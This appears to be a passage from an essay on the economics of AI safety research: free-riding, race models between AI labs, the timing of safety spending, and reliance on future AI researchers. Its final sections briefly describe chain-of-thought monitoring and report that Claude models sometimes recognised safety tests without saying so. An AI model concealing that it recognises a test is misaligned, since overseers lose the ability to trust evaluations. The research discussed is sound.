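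The waiting problem also depends on whether researchers publish their failures. In the models of experimentation with public results, a party can learn from another's failed approach without repeating it. If AI developers publish successes but keep failures private, a party that waits learns less, which weakens its reason to wait. But several developers may then spend years on the same failed approach.

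## What happens when the contributors are also racing each other?

AI developers can gain by getting ahead of one another, which the models so far do not include. A developer that moves staff or computing power from capability research to safety may lose customers to a rival, while a catastrophe at either company could ruin both. Competition therefore makes it more expensive to contribute to safety, and it leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up before developers need it.

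### Why firms race towards a bad outcome

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

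Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, whichever of two firms builds it, and that a catastrophe costs each firm 120. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 100. The expected value of building AGI is then 50 − 60 = −10, even for a firm certain to win. But if one firm is going to build it anyway, the other expects −60 if it stays out and −35 if it joins with an even chance of winning. Both firms therefore race, although both would be better off if neither did. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an account published by the policy school UChicago Harris (2026): a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they had taken part, so they may as well try to win.

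A worse catastrophe would not change the decision. If each firm stood to lose 1,000 from it instead of 120, staying out would be worth −500 and joining −475, so joining would still be better by 25. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same effect in a model where two players choose when to deploy AGI. The loss from a catastrophe appears on both sides of each player's comparison and cancels out, so it deters neither of them.

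The cancellation depends on the rival going ahead regardless. If one firm's restraint led the other to hold back too, it would avoid the catastrophe, so the full harm would count in the firm's decision. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to a safer and slower approach. In the earlier five-party example, the others contributed less when one party contributed more, but in a race, one firm's caution can reduce the pressure on its rivals to cut corners.

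### Keeping pace with a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A firm's speed ranges from 0, a pause, to 1, the fastest possible development. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, both face some probability per unit of time, called the hazard, of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

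Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profit at the rate α and lowers its rival's at the smaller rate β. Development costs nothing, so a firm's only reasons to slow down are the hazard and its rival's response.

Suppose that the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. If both firms keep level with the threshold instead of racing, each gives up 1 − g units of capability per period. The loss of its own capability costs a firm α per unit, but it gets β back because its rival is also less capable. Pacing is therefore at least as good as racing for both firms if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets nothing back, so it gains from slowing down only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α. These two cutoffs determine which strategies can be equilibria when firms respond only to the current state:

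- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

When the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The equivalent hazard, 0.9, lies between them. With their discount rate of 3, two firms that start at the threshold each get 0.40 if both pace and 0.34 if both race, measured against their initial profit. But a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing too.

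The pacing equilibrium allows one firm to be behind the other at times. The firm that is behind races to catch up, and a leader at or above the threshold waits for it, provided the threshold isn't too far below the leader's position. If the threshold is far below, waiting would take so long that the leader prefers to race and keep its lead. So firms that have already moved well beyond what safety research can support may be unable to return to pacing, even where pacing would have been an equilibrium from the start.

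Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by staying level with the threshold. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.45 would then rule out permanent racing, whereas at the slower rate it would be too low to sustain pacing. Safety progress can have less effect if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. A racing equilibrium can then survive even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

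Secrecy makes pacing harder. If rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, the firm can secretly race ahead and keep its lead after they respond. In the middle range, firms can then sustain pacing only if the delay before deployment is short enough.

### Safety knowledge in Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) replaces the threshold with a stock of safety knowledge. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Reaching the end of this period earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all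 three stand to gain.

The hazard at any time is

hazard = (danger of current models + danger from advancing) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first danger depends on how capable the models are, and the second also depends on how fast they are improving. Safety research adds to S at the monthly rate

0.086 × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)]

where s is the share of computing power spent on safety. Half of the learning at the usual 5 per cent share would happen without any dedicated computing power. The other half has diminishing returns, so four times the safety share makes learning only one and a half times as fast. At 5 per cent, a year adds 1.03 units of knowledge and cuts the hazard to about 36 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. The knowledge does not depreciate, so it also protects every later and more capable model.

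Gan compares racing with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their combined payoff. The table also includes a case in which the labs choose separately but speed does not affect who wins the prize. The final stock of knowledge is the monthly addition of 0.086 multiplied by the length of the period.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Safety knowledge at the end | Probability of catastrophe |
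|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 1.6 | 75% |
| Prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 4.7 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.9 | 6% |

Each lab does the same amount of safety research per month in all three cases, but racing labs finish with about a quarter of the knowledge they would have under the common rule because they leave less time for it to accumulate. A race can therefore reduce the stock of safety knowledge even if no lab cuts back on safety research.

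Racing labs don't slow down because each requires a much larger reduction in hazard to accept a delay than the labs would under the common rule. If H is the total hazard over the takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75 per cent corresponds to an H of 1.39. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month of delay if it lowers H by at least 0.0025, enough to offset receiving their payoff a month later. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.0825. Of the 0.08 difference, 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and 0.075 because a delay lowers its odds of winning the prize.

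The first of these reasons is ordinary free-riding. It greatly amplifies the effect of the contest, though it looks minor in the sum, because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives every gain from speed three times as much relative weight. If each lab counted all the hazard it added but still competed for the prize, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 per cent.

Restraint by a single lab has a more limited effect. If one lab adopts the research share set by the common rule, the other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. But when the prize is small compared with what every lab gains from a safe takeoff, a little restraint by one lab makes the others speed up in this model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' more hopeful result therefore depends on the details of the race.

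If every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. They would all advance together, so none could gain a lead by doing more research, and each lab's work would affect everyone's timing and risk in the same proportion. Gan notes that real releases are delayed, leave out some private research and also reach foreign rivals.

All these figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on capability research and chose the strength of the contest to produce that share. When the starting probability of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 4 per cent and, on average, free-riding on the shared hazard explains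 more of the gap than the contest does. When the starting probability is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest can produce the assumed research share.

The 69 months also depend on two generous assumptions about delay. The first is that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so it is almost 2,900 times as large by the end and even a tiny research share eventually completes the takeoff. The second is that safety knowledge keeps growing by the same amount each month, no matter how long capability research has nearly stood still. If waiting produced no safety knowledge, even labs under the common rule would have no reason to slow down. It is more plausible that racing leaves too little time for safety research than that the right delay is close to 51 months.

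### When safer models lead to faster racing

In Gan's model, more safety research reduces the risk, but the labs respond by racing faster. The next table shows what happens when every lab must spend a larger share of its computing power on safety.

| Safety share | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
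| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

At a safety share of 25 per cent, the labs learn about 1.6 times as fast, but they also move all the computing power that had served customers into capability research and finish in about 16 months. The risk falls to 53.6 per cent. Gan's figures for faster learning imply that it would have fallen to about 46 per cent if capability research had stayed at half of computing power, so the faster race cancels about a quarter of the improvement. For the same reason, Gan expects the safety audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed in September 2026, to reduce risk without slowing the race.

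An earlier model of the trade-off between safety and performance led to a similar warning. According to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, technical safety research alone may not be enough to make AI safe, and people also need to think about how they deploy and govern that research.

This response resembles dynamic free-riding, except that the other labs take more risk instead of contributing less. Both responses make an extra unit of safety knowledge worth less to the lab that supplies it. A lab that publishes a new safety method would have to allow for both.

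Fudenberg and Koh conclude instead that faster safety progress makes restraint easier, because they assume that firms can avoid all risk by staying at the threshold. In Gan's model, every speed carries some risk, and extra knowledge reduces what a racing lab would gain from another month of delay. Which result applies to AI depends on whether safety research can establish a capability level safe enough to make waiting there worthwhile. If research only makes each level somewhat less dangerous, developers may use part of the improvement to go faster.

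### The choice that the race models leave out

Neither model can show whether racing developers would contribute too little to safety knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. Gan fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety, explaining that a lab free to choose would move computing power from customers to safety because serving customers earns nothing in the model. Every lab in the model also learns at the same rate, so none can save effort by relying on another's safety research.

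Models in which racing developers choose how much to add to a shared, lasting stock of safety knowledge are hard to find. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models rivals that divide their spending between safety and performance, where safety determines the probability of a disaster. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft student thesis, models two teams that invest in capabilities or safety and finds that either kind of investment helps the leader deter the follower. In both models, developers choose how much to invest in safety, but that investment apparently does not add to a stock of knowledge that rivals can use and build on.

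The calculations below use Gan's hazard formula to illustrate what such a choice would involve, but they are not results of Gan's model. They start from the cumulative hazard of 1.39 that racing labs face after their usual safety research, and they assume that all labs can use any extra knowledge and that no lab changes speed.

One extra unit of knowledge multiplies the cumulative hazard by e^(−1), or about 0.37. If nobody else adds any, a lab's unit lowers the hazard by 0.88, from 1.39 to 0.51. If others have already added one unit, the lab's unit lowers it by only 0.32, from 0.51 to 0.19. So a lab that expects others to contribute has less reason to do so itself.

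What matters to a lab in the end is the probability of a catastrophe, and that does not always follow the same pattern.

| Probability without extra knowledge | After one unit | After two units | Reduction from first unit | Reduction from second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 4% | 15 points | 6 points |
| 75% | 40% | 17% | 35 points | 23 points |
| 99% | 82% | 46% | 17 points | 35 points |

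Suppose each of three labs values its own survival at 100 and loses 30 by supplying a unit of knowledge, including the ground it gives up in the race. When the starting risk is 75 per cent, the first unit is worth 35 to each lab, so one lab would supply it if nobody else did. The second is worth only 23 to each, so nobody supplies it, even though it would be worth 69 to the three labs together. They stop at one unit, although three would be best for the group. Each lab would also rather wait for another to supply the first unit, because whoever goes first removes the others' reason to contribute.

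At a starting risk of 99 per cent, the effect reverses. The first unit costs 30 and is worth only 17 to the lab that supplies it, so no lab would supply it alone if all the labs decided once and at the same time. Once one lab has supplied it, a second unit is worth 35 to another lab. If the labs can see the stock and respond, a lab can therefore profit by going first, since it pays 30 and gains 53 from the two units together. With this formula, the value of further knowledge rises until the probability of catastrophe has fallen to 63 per cent, then declines. One lab's contribution could thus make others more willing to contribute while the danger is extreme, and less willing as it becomes manageable.

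The reductions of 0.88 and 0.32 assume that the knowledge is available before the takeoff begins, and knowledge that arrives later removes less. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months, so a unit that arrives at month 15 would still remove 0.66 if nobody else had added any. A unit that arrives at month 18 would remove nothing. Later contributions by others also reduce what a lab gains by contributing early. If a lab expects another to add a unit at month 15, it can expect its own unit at the start to remove only 0.46 instead of 0.88.

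The labs would probably also change their speed. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, racing labs go faster, which cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk. That would make each unit of safety knowledge less valuable to the lab that supplies it, and could mean that no lab supplies even the first unit.

### Private reasons to invest in safety

The illustration counts only the benefit of avoiding a shared catastrophe. Some safety work also earns money for the company that does it, and competition can then increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms. For example, travel agencies might use the model to answer customers, and an agency's reputation would suffer if its chatbot gave bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

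Safety training reduces a firm's losses from such errors, so it can compete more strongly and take sales from its rivals. Because each firm counts the sales it gains but not those its rivals lose, the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The wish to take the prize from others makes labs go too fast in Gan's race, but a similar motive leads to more safety in Tsoy's market because the firms themselves bear the losses from unsafe products.

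The provider is more like a contributor to a public good. Its safety training improves the model for every firm, but bargaining over fees gives it only part of the gain, so it may invest too little. Each firm wants a certain level of safety and adds only what the provider has not supplied, so the firms do nothing once the provider has done enough.

For example, suppose each firm wants safety training equivalent to 100 of its own examples, and the provider's more general examples are worth the square root of their number. If the provider trains on 2,500 examples, they are worth 50 to each firm, which adds 50 of its own. If the provider trains on 3,600, each firm adds only 40. The firms save money, but their products are no safer until the provider exceeds 10,000 examples. As in the static model, one party's contribution replaces another's. The firms' cutbacks can completely cancel the provider's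 extra work, whereas the faster racing in Gan's model cancels only part of the gain from safety research.

Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model and considers more ordinary failures, such as toxic language, unqualified advice and help with misconduct. A catastrophe that destroyed all the competitors would leave the safer company no customers to win, so this market incentive would do little to prevent it directly. The incentive could still lead companies to fund training methods that reduce both kinds of risk.

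However, companies may not share such methods. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a speculative forum post, suggests that decision-makers at leading AI companies may have incentives to keep some important safety research proprietary. Competition could then lead companies to do more safety research but share less of it.

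## Does expecting others to do the work later delay it now?

Expecting others to work later usually delays work now, but it affects some parties more than others. Parties that care less or face higher costs hold back because they expect others to fill the gap. Patient funders hold back because they can wait until impatient ones have spent their money. In safety research, the later contributors also include AI systems that do part of the research. Waiting for these systems is sometimes free-riding and sometimes a way to save money.

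### Who holds back when the parties differ?

With the methods that Dockner, Jorgensen and colleagues survey in *Differential Games in Economics and Management Science*, one can also solve the earlier quadratic game for unequal parties. Suppose that A and B build a shared stock x of safety knowledge. Each contributes less as the stock grows, and R is the amount by which B cuts its yearly contribution for each extra unit. A's steady contribution u then satisfies

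cu(r + δ + R) = a − bx

Here a − bx is A's marginal benefit, c sets how fast A's marginal cost rises, r is A's discount rate and δ is depreciation. The same condition holds for B, with B's own values and A's reaction. How much A holds back depends on how large B's reaction is compared with A's r + δ, and likewise for B.

In the table's baseline, both parties have a = 1, b = 0.01, c = 1, a discount rate of 5 per cent and depreciation of 5 per cent. Each row changes one thing from this baseline. The arrows point from the value under committed plans to the value under stock-dependent strategies.

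| Difference between A and B | Stock | A's yearly contribution | B's yearly contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 → 74.4 | 2.00 → 1.86 | 2.00 → 1.86 |
| B benefits half as much | 75.0 → 70.3 | 2.50 → 2.48 | 1.25 → 1.04 |
| B's costs are four times as high | 71.4 → 68.4 | 2.86 → 2.88 | 0.71 → 0.54 |
| A discounts at 2%, B at 20% | 78.5 → 73.7 | 3.07 → 2.80 | 0.86 → 0.89 |

When B cares less than A or faces higher costs, B does almost all of the dynamic free-riding. B knows that A will respond strongly to any gap in knowledge, while A can expect little response from B. A small developer working alongside a large, well-funded institute might be in B's position.

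Patience reverses the pattern, so A, the more patient party, holds back. A cares about later years, so B's expected cutbacks in those years weigh more heavily on its decision. B discounts the future so heavily that it hardly cares how A will respond later, and it even contributes slightly more because the smaller stock makes each unit more valuable.

Unequal patience can also change how parties respond to each other on projects that pay off only when finished. In the earlier models of such projects, one party's progress encouraged the others. Bhattacharya, Tokovenko and Sardana (2017), in *Heterogeneity, impatience, and dynamic private provision of a discrete public good*, find that if the gap in patience is large enough, the impatient party's contributions become substitutes instead.

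### Impatient funders first, patient funders later

Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studies funders who decide only when to give, unlike the parties above, who decide how much. Each funder has a fixed budget for a public good and earns interest on whatever it hasn't spent. Funders care about the total spent at each moment, whoever spends it, and further spending brings diminishing returns. They differ in how heavily they discount the future.

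In the simplest versions of the model, the patient funder spends nothing early on and the impatient funder spends nothing later. Suppose each has $100 million, the interest rate is 5 per cent, and the benefit from each year's spending is the logarithm of the amount spent. The impatient funder discounts at 10 per cent a year and the patient one at 2 per cent. A funder acting alone would then spend a share of its money each year equal to its discount rate, so the impatient funder would start at $10 million a year and the patient one at $2 million.

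If both commit to a schedule at the start, the impatient funder begins at $12 million a year and the patient one at zero. The impatient funder spends faster than it would alone because it knows that patient money will pay for the later years. It runs out after

T = (1/ρ₁) × ln(1 + ρ₁B₁/ρ₂B₂)

years, where ρ is a funder's discount rate, B is its budget, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the impatient and the patient funder. In the example, T is 17.9 years. By then the patient funder's money has grown to $245 million, and it starts to spend 2 per cent of it a year.

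| Total spending per year, $ million | Now | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with committed schedules | 12.0 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 9.5 |
| Each spends as if it were alone | 12.0 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Both spend 10% of their money a year | 20.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

The equilibrium is wasteful for both funders. The impatient funder would not mind postponing a little spending from year 1 to year 17, and the patient funder would welcome it. After the switch, the patient funder would not mind moving a little spending from year 40 to year 18, and the impatient funder would welcome that. If each funder agreed to the change it does not mind, both would gain.

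Trammell also finds that impatient funders have a first-mover advantage. If the impatient funder in the example could commit to a schedule before the patient one chose its own, it would start at $14.5 million a year and run out after 11.8 years. Total spending would then drop suddenly from $8.0 million to $3.6 million a year. The patient funder could not prevent this by refusing to pay, because it cares too much about the years that follow. If the funders can instead respond to everything that has happened so far, the game has many equilibria, some efficient.

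Funders in the model have fixed budgets, so it shows them free-riding only on the timing of their spending, not giving too little in total. The model also treats the public good as a flow of spending and leaves out any stock of knowledge that remains after the money is spent. The most important difference between the model and AI safety may be the deadline. If dangerous systems arrive in year 10, the patient funder in the example will have contributed nothing, and its savings may come too late to help. A funder that expected them by then would place little value on spending in year 18, however much it cared about future generations, and would behave like an impatient funder.

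When one funder saves, others may simply spend more now. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) raised this problem in a podcast interview with Trammell on patient philanthropy. Trammell thought it likely that for every dollar the podcast's listeners saved, the large foundation Open Philanthropy would on average spend a dollar more. A patient donor might do better to promise matching funds in 20 years' time, which would give less patient funders a reason to slow down. The forum post *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience* adds that this conflict should not arise between funders who share the same values and beliefs. Many philanthropic funders of AI safety want similar things, so disagreement about when the danger will come may divide them more than differences in patience do.

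Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, treat these funders as a single decision-maker. They tentatively conclude that the group should spend at least 5 per cent of its capital each year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. They estimated that it was spending at most 3 per cent. This suggests spending was too slow, but it cannot show that free-riding was the cause, because free-riding requires more than one decision-maker.

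### Waiting for AI to do the research

AI systems that do safety research give everyone a new reason to wait. If these systems can do the same work next year at a fraction of what it would cost a team of people now, postponing it may be good for the whole group. Waiting is free-riding only when a party waits because it expects someone else to pay for the work.

Suppose a set of safety tests would cost $10 million to build now, and AI systems will be able to build them for $4 million in two years. Three developers would use the tests until they become obsolete ten years from now. The table shows each developer's total benefit minus what it pays, in millions of undiscounted dollars.

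| Yearly value to each developer | It pays now | It pays in two years | Another pays in two years | All three, built now | All three, built in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −2 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 14 | 15.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 50 | 44 |
| 4 | 30 | 28 | 32 | 110 | 92 |

At a yearly value of 0.8, waiting is the right choice for the group because the lower cost saves $6 million, while two years without the tests cost the three developers only $4.8 million. At a value of 2, a developer that will have to pay either way still prefers to wait, even though waiting makes the group worse off. As in the static problem, the developer ignores what its rivals lose in the meantime.

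The last row is the only one in which the delay depends on expecting someone else to pay. A developer that had to pay either way would build the tests now, for a net gain of 30, rather than wait for a gain of 28. If it expects a rival to build them in two years, it waits and gains 32, while the group loses 18. To tell whether a party is waiting for this reason, one can ask whether it would still wait if it knew it would have to pay later itself.

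Cheaper research also makes it more believable that somebody will pay for it. At a yearly value of 0.8, no developer would buy the tests for $10 million, so none could count on a rival to buy them. At $4 million, any developer would find them worth buying alone. By making research cheaper, AI researchers can strengthen both the good reason to wait and the temptation to free-ride.

The savings may also arrive too late to use. Cook considers the case where automated science predictably comes just before AGI. The earlier spending model allows for this crudely, by letting funders spend all their remaining money after a "fire alarm" and possibly get more for it than before. Cook acknowledges a subtle flaw in that part of the model. He guesses that money will most likely not be useful by then, which favours giving more now.

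Later research by AI systems also differs from a later donation because its value depends on earlier safety work. Developers must be able to tell whether an AI researcher's results are sound and whether it is pursuing its assigned goals. If they cannot, the cheap work in the table may be worth much less than its stated value. Methods for checking this work therefore complement AI research, and postponing them until AI researchers are available would defeat much of their purpose.

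### When safety research should come first

How much AI improves safety research directly affects how much of that research should be done early. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a single AI company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Safety knowledge follows the same law as in Gan's race model. A regulator wants to minimise the risk of catastrophe over the takeoff period, while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any new capability is delayed.

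Suppose a company takes the extra computing power for safety from what it uses to serve customers, so that capability research keeps its usual pace. Gan shows that the ratio of safety computing power to customer computing power should then start high and fall over time. Safety knowledge protects against the danger still ahead, so gaining it becomes less valuable as the remaining danger shrinks. Meanwhile, a given share of computing power becomes more valuable to customers as the company gets more chips and better models.

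In Gan's main scenario, this ratio should fall by at least 10.5 per cent a month, which would roughly halve it in six months, as long as neither use hits a limit. Front-loading in this way lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting probability is lower, while customers lose about two months' worth of average service. These figures depend on the same assumed scenario as those of the race model.

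The case for going early reverses if safety research becomes productive quickly enough. The ratio should rise over time only when

growth of safety productivity > λ/A + G/2 − r + q/2

Here λ is the current hazard and A is the total hazard still ahead, so λ/A is the rate at which the remaining hazard shrinks. G is the growth rate of computing power, r is the discount rate, and q is the growth rate of model quality. Even without the first and last terms, safety productivity would have to grow by more than 5.5 per cent a month in the main scenario.

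If productivity rises steadily with capability, it must also increase more than 3.16-fold between the start and end of the takeoff to reverse the result. Gan tests a threefold increase, which never reverses it. A larger increase might, but not near the end of the takeoff, when A shrinks towards zero and λ/A becomes very large. In this model, expecting AI to double safety researchers' output is therefore no reason to postpone safety work, but expecting a tenfold increase could be, depending on when it arrives.

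Gan assumes that the output of safety research depends on its share of computing power, not the amount. That seems less apt for AI researchers, since a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many of them. If the part of safety research that uses computing power instead grows with the square root of the company's total computing power, the growth of computing power no longer favours early work, though the shrinking danger and the improving models still do. The result also requires that the danger end with the takeoff period and that a lost unit of customer service count equally whenever it occurs. If danger continues after the takeoff period, the ratio falls more slowly.

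Gan's schedule is for a single regulated company, which has no rivals to rely on, so it shows what would be efficient rather than what competing companies would choose. Dynamic free-riding pushes competing companies in the opposite direction, towards waiting for somebody else to do the work.

### Working before anyone knows the deadline

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the main reasons for working early and for working late in an essay on reducing existential risk. His case for waiting rests on "nearsightedness", meaning that people see distant problems less clearly. A researcher who starts decades ahead may therefore work on the wrong risk, or on something mainstream AI research would have solved anyway. Ord thought specific research done so early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

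Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction is more useful before it has grown. Training and attracting researchers early gives them more time to contribute, and Ord suggests that an hour spent on building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research must also be done in stages, so adding more people at the end cannot fully replace the missing years, though Ord was least certain about how much this matters.

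Ord concluded that specific research could mostly wait for later decades, at a time when surveyed experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040. The same reasoning favours specific research once the systems are close enough to study. It also gives contributors with different strengths a reason to act at different times, which can look like free-riding. For example, a funder that trains researchers now and leaves the experiments to others may contribute just as much as they do.

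However, nobody knows how close the deadline is, and Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that this uncertainty favours earlier work. Each contribution matters more if AI comes soon, because only those already working on its safety can help. If it comes late, many people will have had time to work on the problem, so one more contribution will add little.

Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of solving the problem rises with the logarithm of the total work done, which makes the value of one more unit proportional to 1 divided by that total. The value of work aimed at early AI, relative to work aimed at late AI, is then the product of three ratios:

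- how likely early AI is compared with late AI, with a median estimate of 0.22
- how well today's work fits each case, with a median estimate of 1.5 in favour of early AI
- how much more work late AI will receive in total, with a median estimate of 10

Multiplying them gives 3.3, so work aimed at the less likely case was about three times as valuable. The estimates came from five to eight researchers at the same institute and varied widely. A second model, in which work now attracts more work later, gave 0.66, which favoured preparing for late AI. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither kind of work was clearly much better, but that people might be neglecting the early case. More recently, Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that deep uncertainty about when AI will transform the world matters most for how people act together, as a portfolio of different efforts.

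The same logic applies to waiting for AI researchers. Suppose people will have done 10 units of safety work when dangerous systems arrive, and AI researchers will raise the total to 1,000 if they arrive first. If that were certain, one more unit of human work now would be worth 1/1,000 on Cotton-Barratt's scale. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the danger comes first, the unit is worth

0.2 × 1/10 + 0.8 × 1/1,000 = 0.0208

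or about 21 times as much. Some 96 per cent of that value comes from the case in which the expected help does not arrive in time. A party that relies on later contributors should therefore ask how likely they are to be late, as well as how much they will do.

### What if early work is obsolete by the time it is needed?

Early safety work may lose much of its value before the danger arrives. If safety methods lose a fifth of their value each year, a method built five years ahead retains only about a third of it. If that method cost $10 million, the protection it still provides in year five has cost about $30 million per unit, compared with $4 million for a new method built by AI. A funder concerned only with the danger in year five would do better to wait, even if it had to pay the full cost itself.

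The calculation changes if the method also prevents harm during those five years, or if the $4 million method might not be ready. In Gan's main scenario, knowledge never loses value. If it does lose value on more capable models, early knowledge reduces later danger only to the extent that it still works on those models, which weakens the case for doing more of the work early. Much of the danger in that scenario comes near the end, so the value of early work could fall sharply.

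Bostrom (2026) gives a reason to leave some safety work until shortly before AGI is fully deployed. He finds that, under many assumptions, the best course for people alive today is to reach AGI capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Researchers could use the pause to study the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like. But a short pause leaves no time for research that must proceed in stages, and Bostrom warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

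Obsolescence affects some kinds of early work much more than others. A filter tuned to one model may be useless on the next, but a trained researcher can move to the new problem. A negative result can save later teams from repeating a failed approach, even after the model it came from is gone. Little is lost if each party leaves short-lived work until it is needed and starts lasting work now. Delay does more harm when nobody starts the lasting work because everyone expects another party, or an AI system, to do it later.

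## How well does AI safety research fit these models?

AI safety research only partly fits these models. Rival developers use one another's published methods, and one important method is becoming less useful as AI models improve. But the evidence does not show how quickly safety knowledge as a whole loses its usefulness, and outsiders see little of what each developer contributes. Scarce talent, competition and other causes could also produce much of the same shortfall as dynamic free-riding.

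### Do rivals use one another's safety research?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. Anthropic, which was founded later, built on it with constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. OpenAI then developed deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, companies have refined this family of methods extensively and still rely on it in their leading systems. Some of the knowledge also moved with people such as Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 paper and later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

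Competing developers also share the practice of reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, checks this text for signs that the model intends to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommend that developers invest in the method alongside other safeguards. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues describe the ability to monitor models as a core part of the company's safety cases, its arguments that a system is safe enough.

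In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, one company's results have changed another's plans. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In it, he named Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised safety tests as tests as an influence on how to approach the field. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems it could solve directly.

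Anthropic's Jacobian lens is an example of a tool that several contributors improved in turn. It averages many measurements, some very noisy, to estimate which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A post on the LessWrong forum introduced a refinement, the R-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combined the R-lens with their own method for discarding the noisiest measurements, and released the code with a demonstration on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Any developer can now use the result, although its release does not prove that a rival has.

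In the last two cases, one contribution made the next more worthwhile. This is the opposite of the substitution that drives dynamic free-riding.

### Methods that others can read but not fully use

Others cannot always apply a published method. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models in which the first describes a model's internal state in words and the second tries to reconstruct the state from that description. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

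Both members of each pair start as copies of the model under study. A rival can therefore use the released code on its own models, though it must pay to train a new pair for each one, and it cannot examine Claude without access to Claude's internals. The idea spills over completely, but the finished tool for Claude is of little use outside Anthropic.

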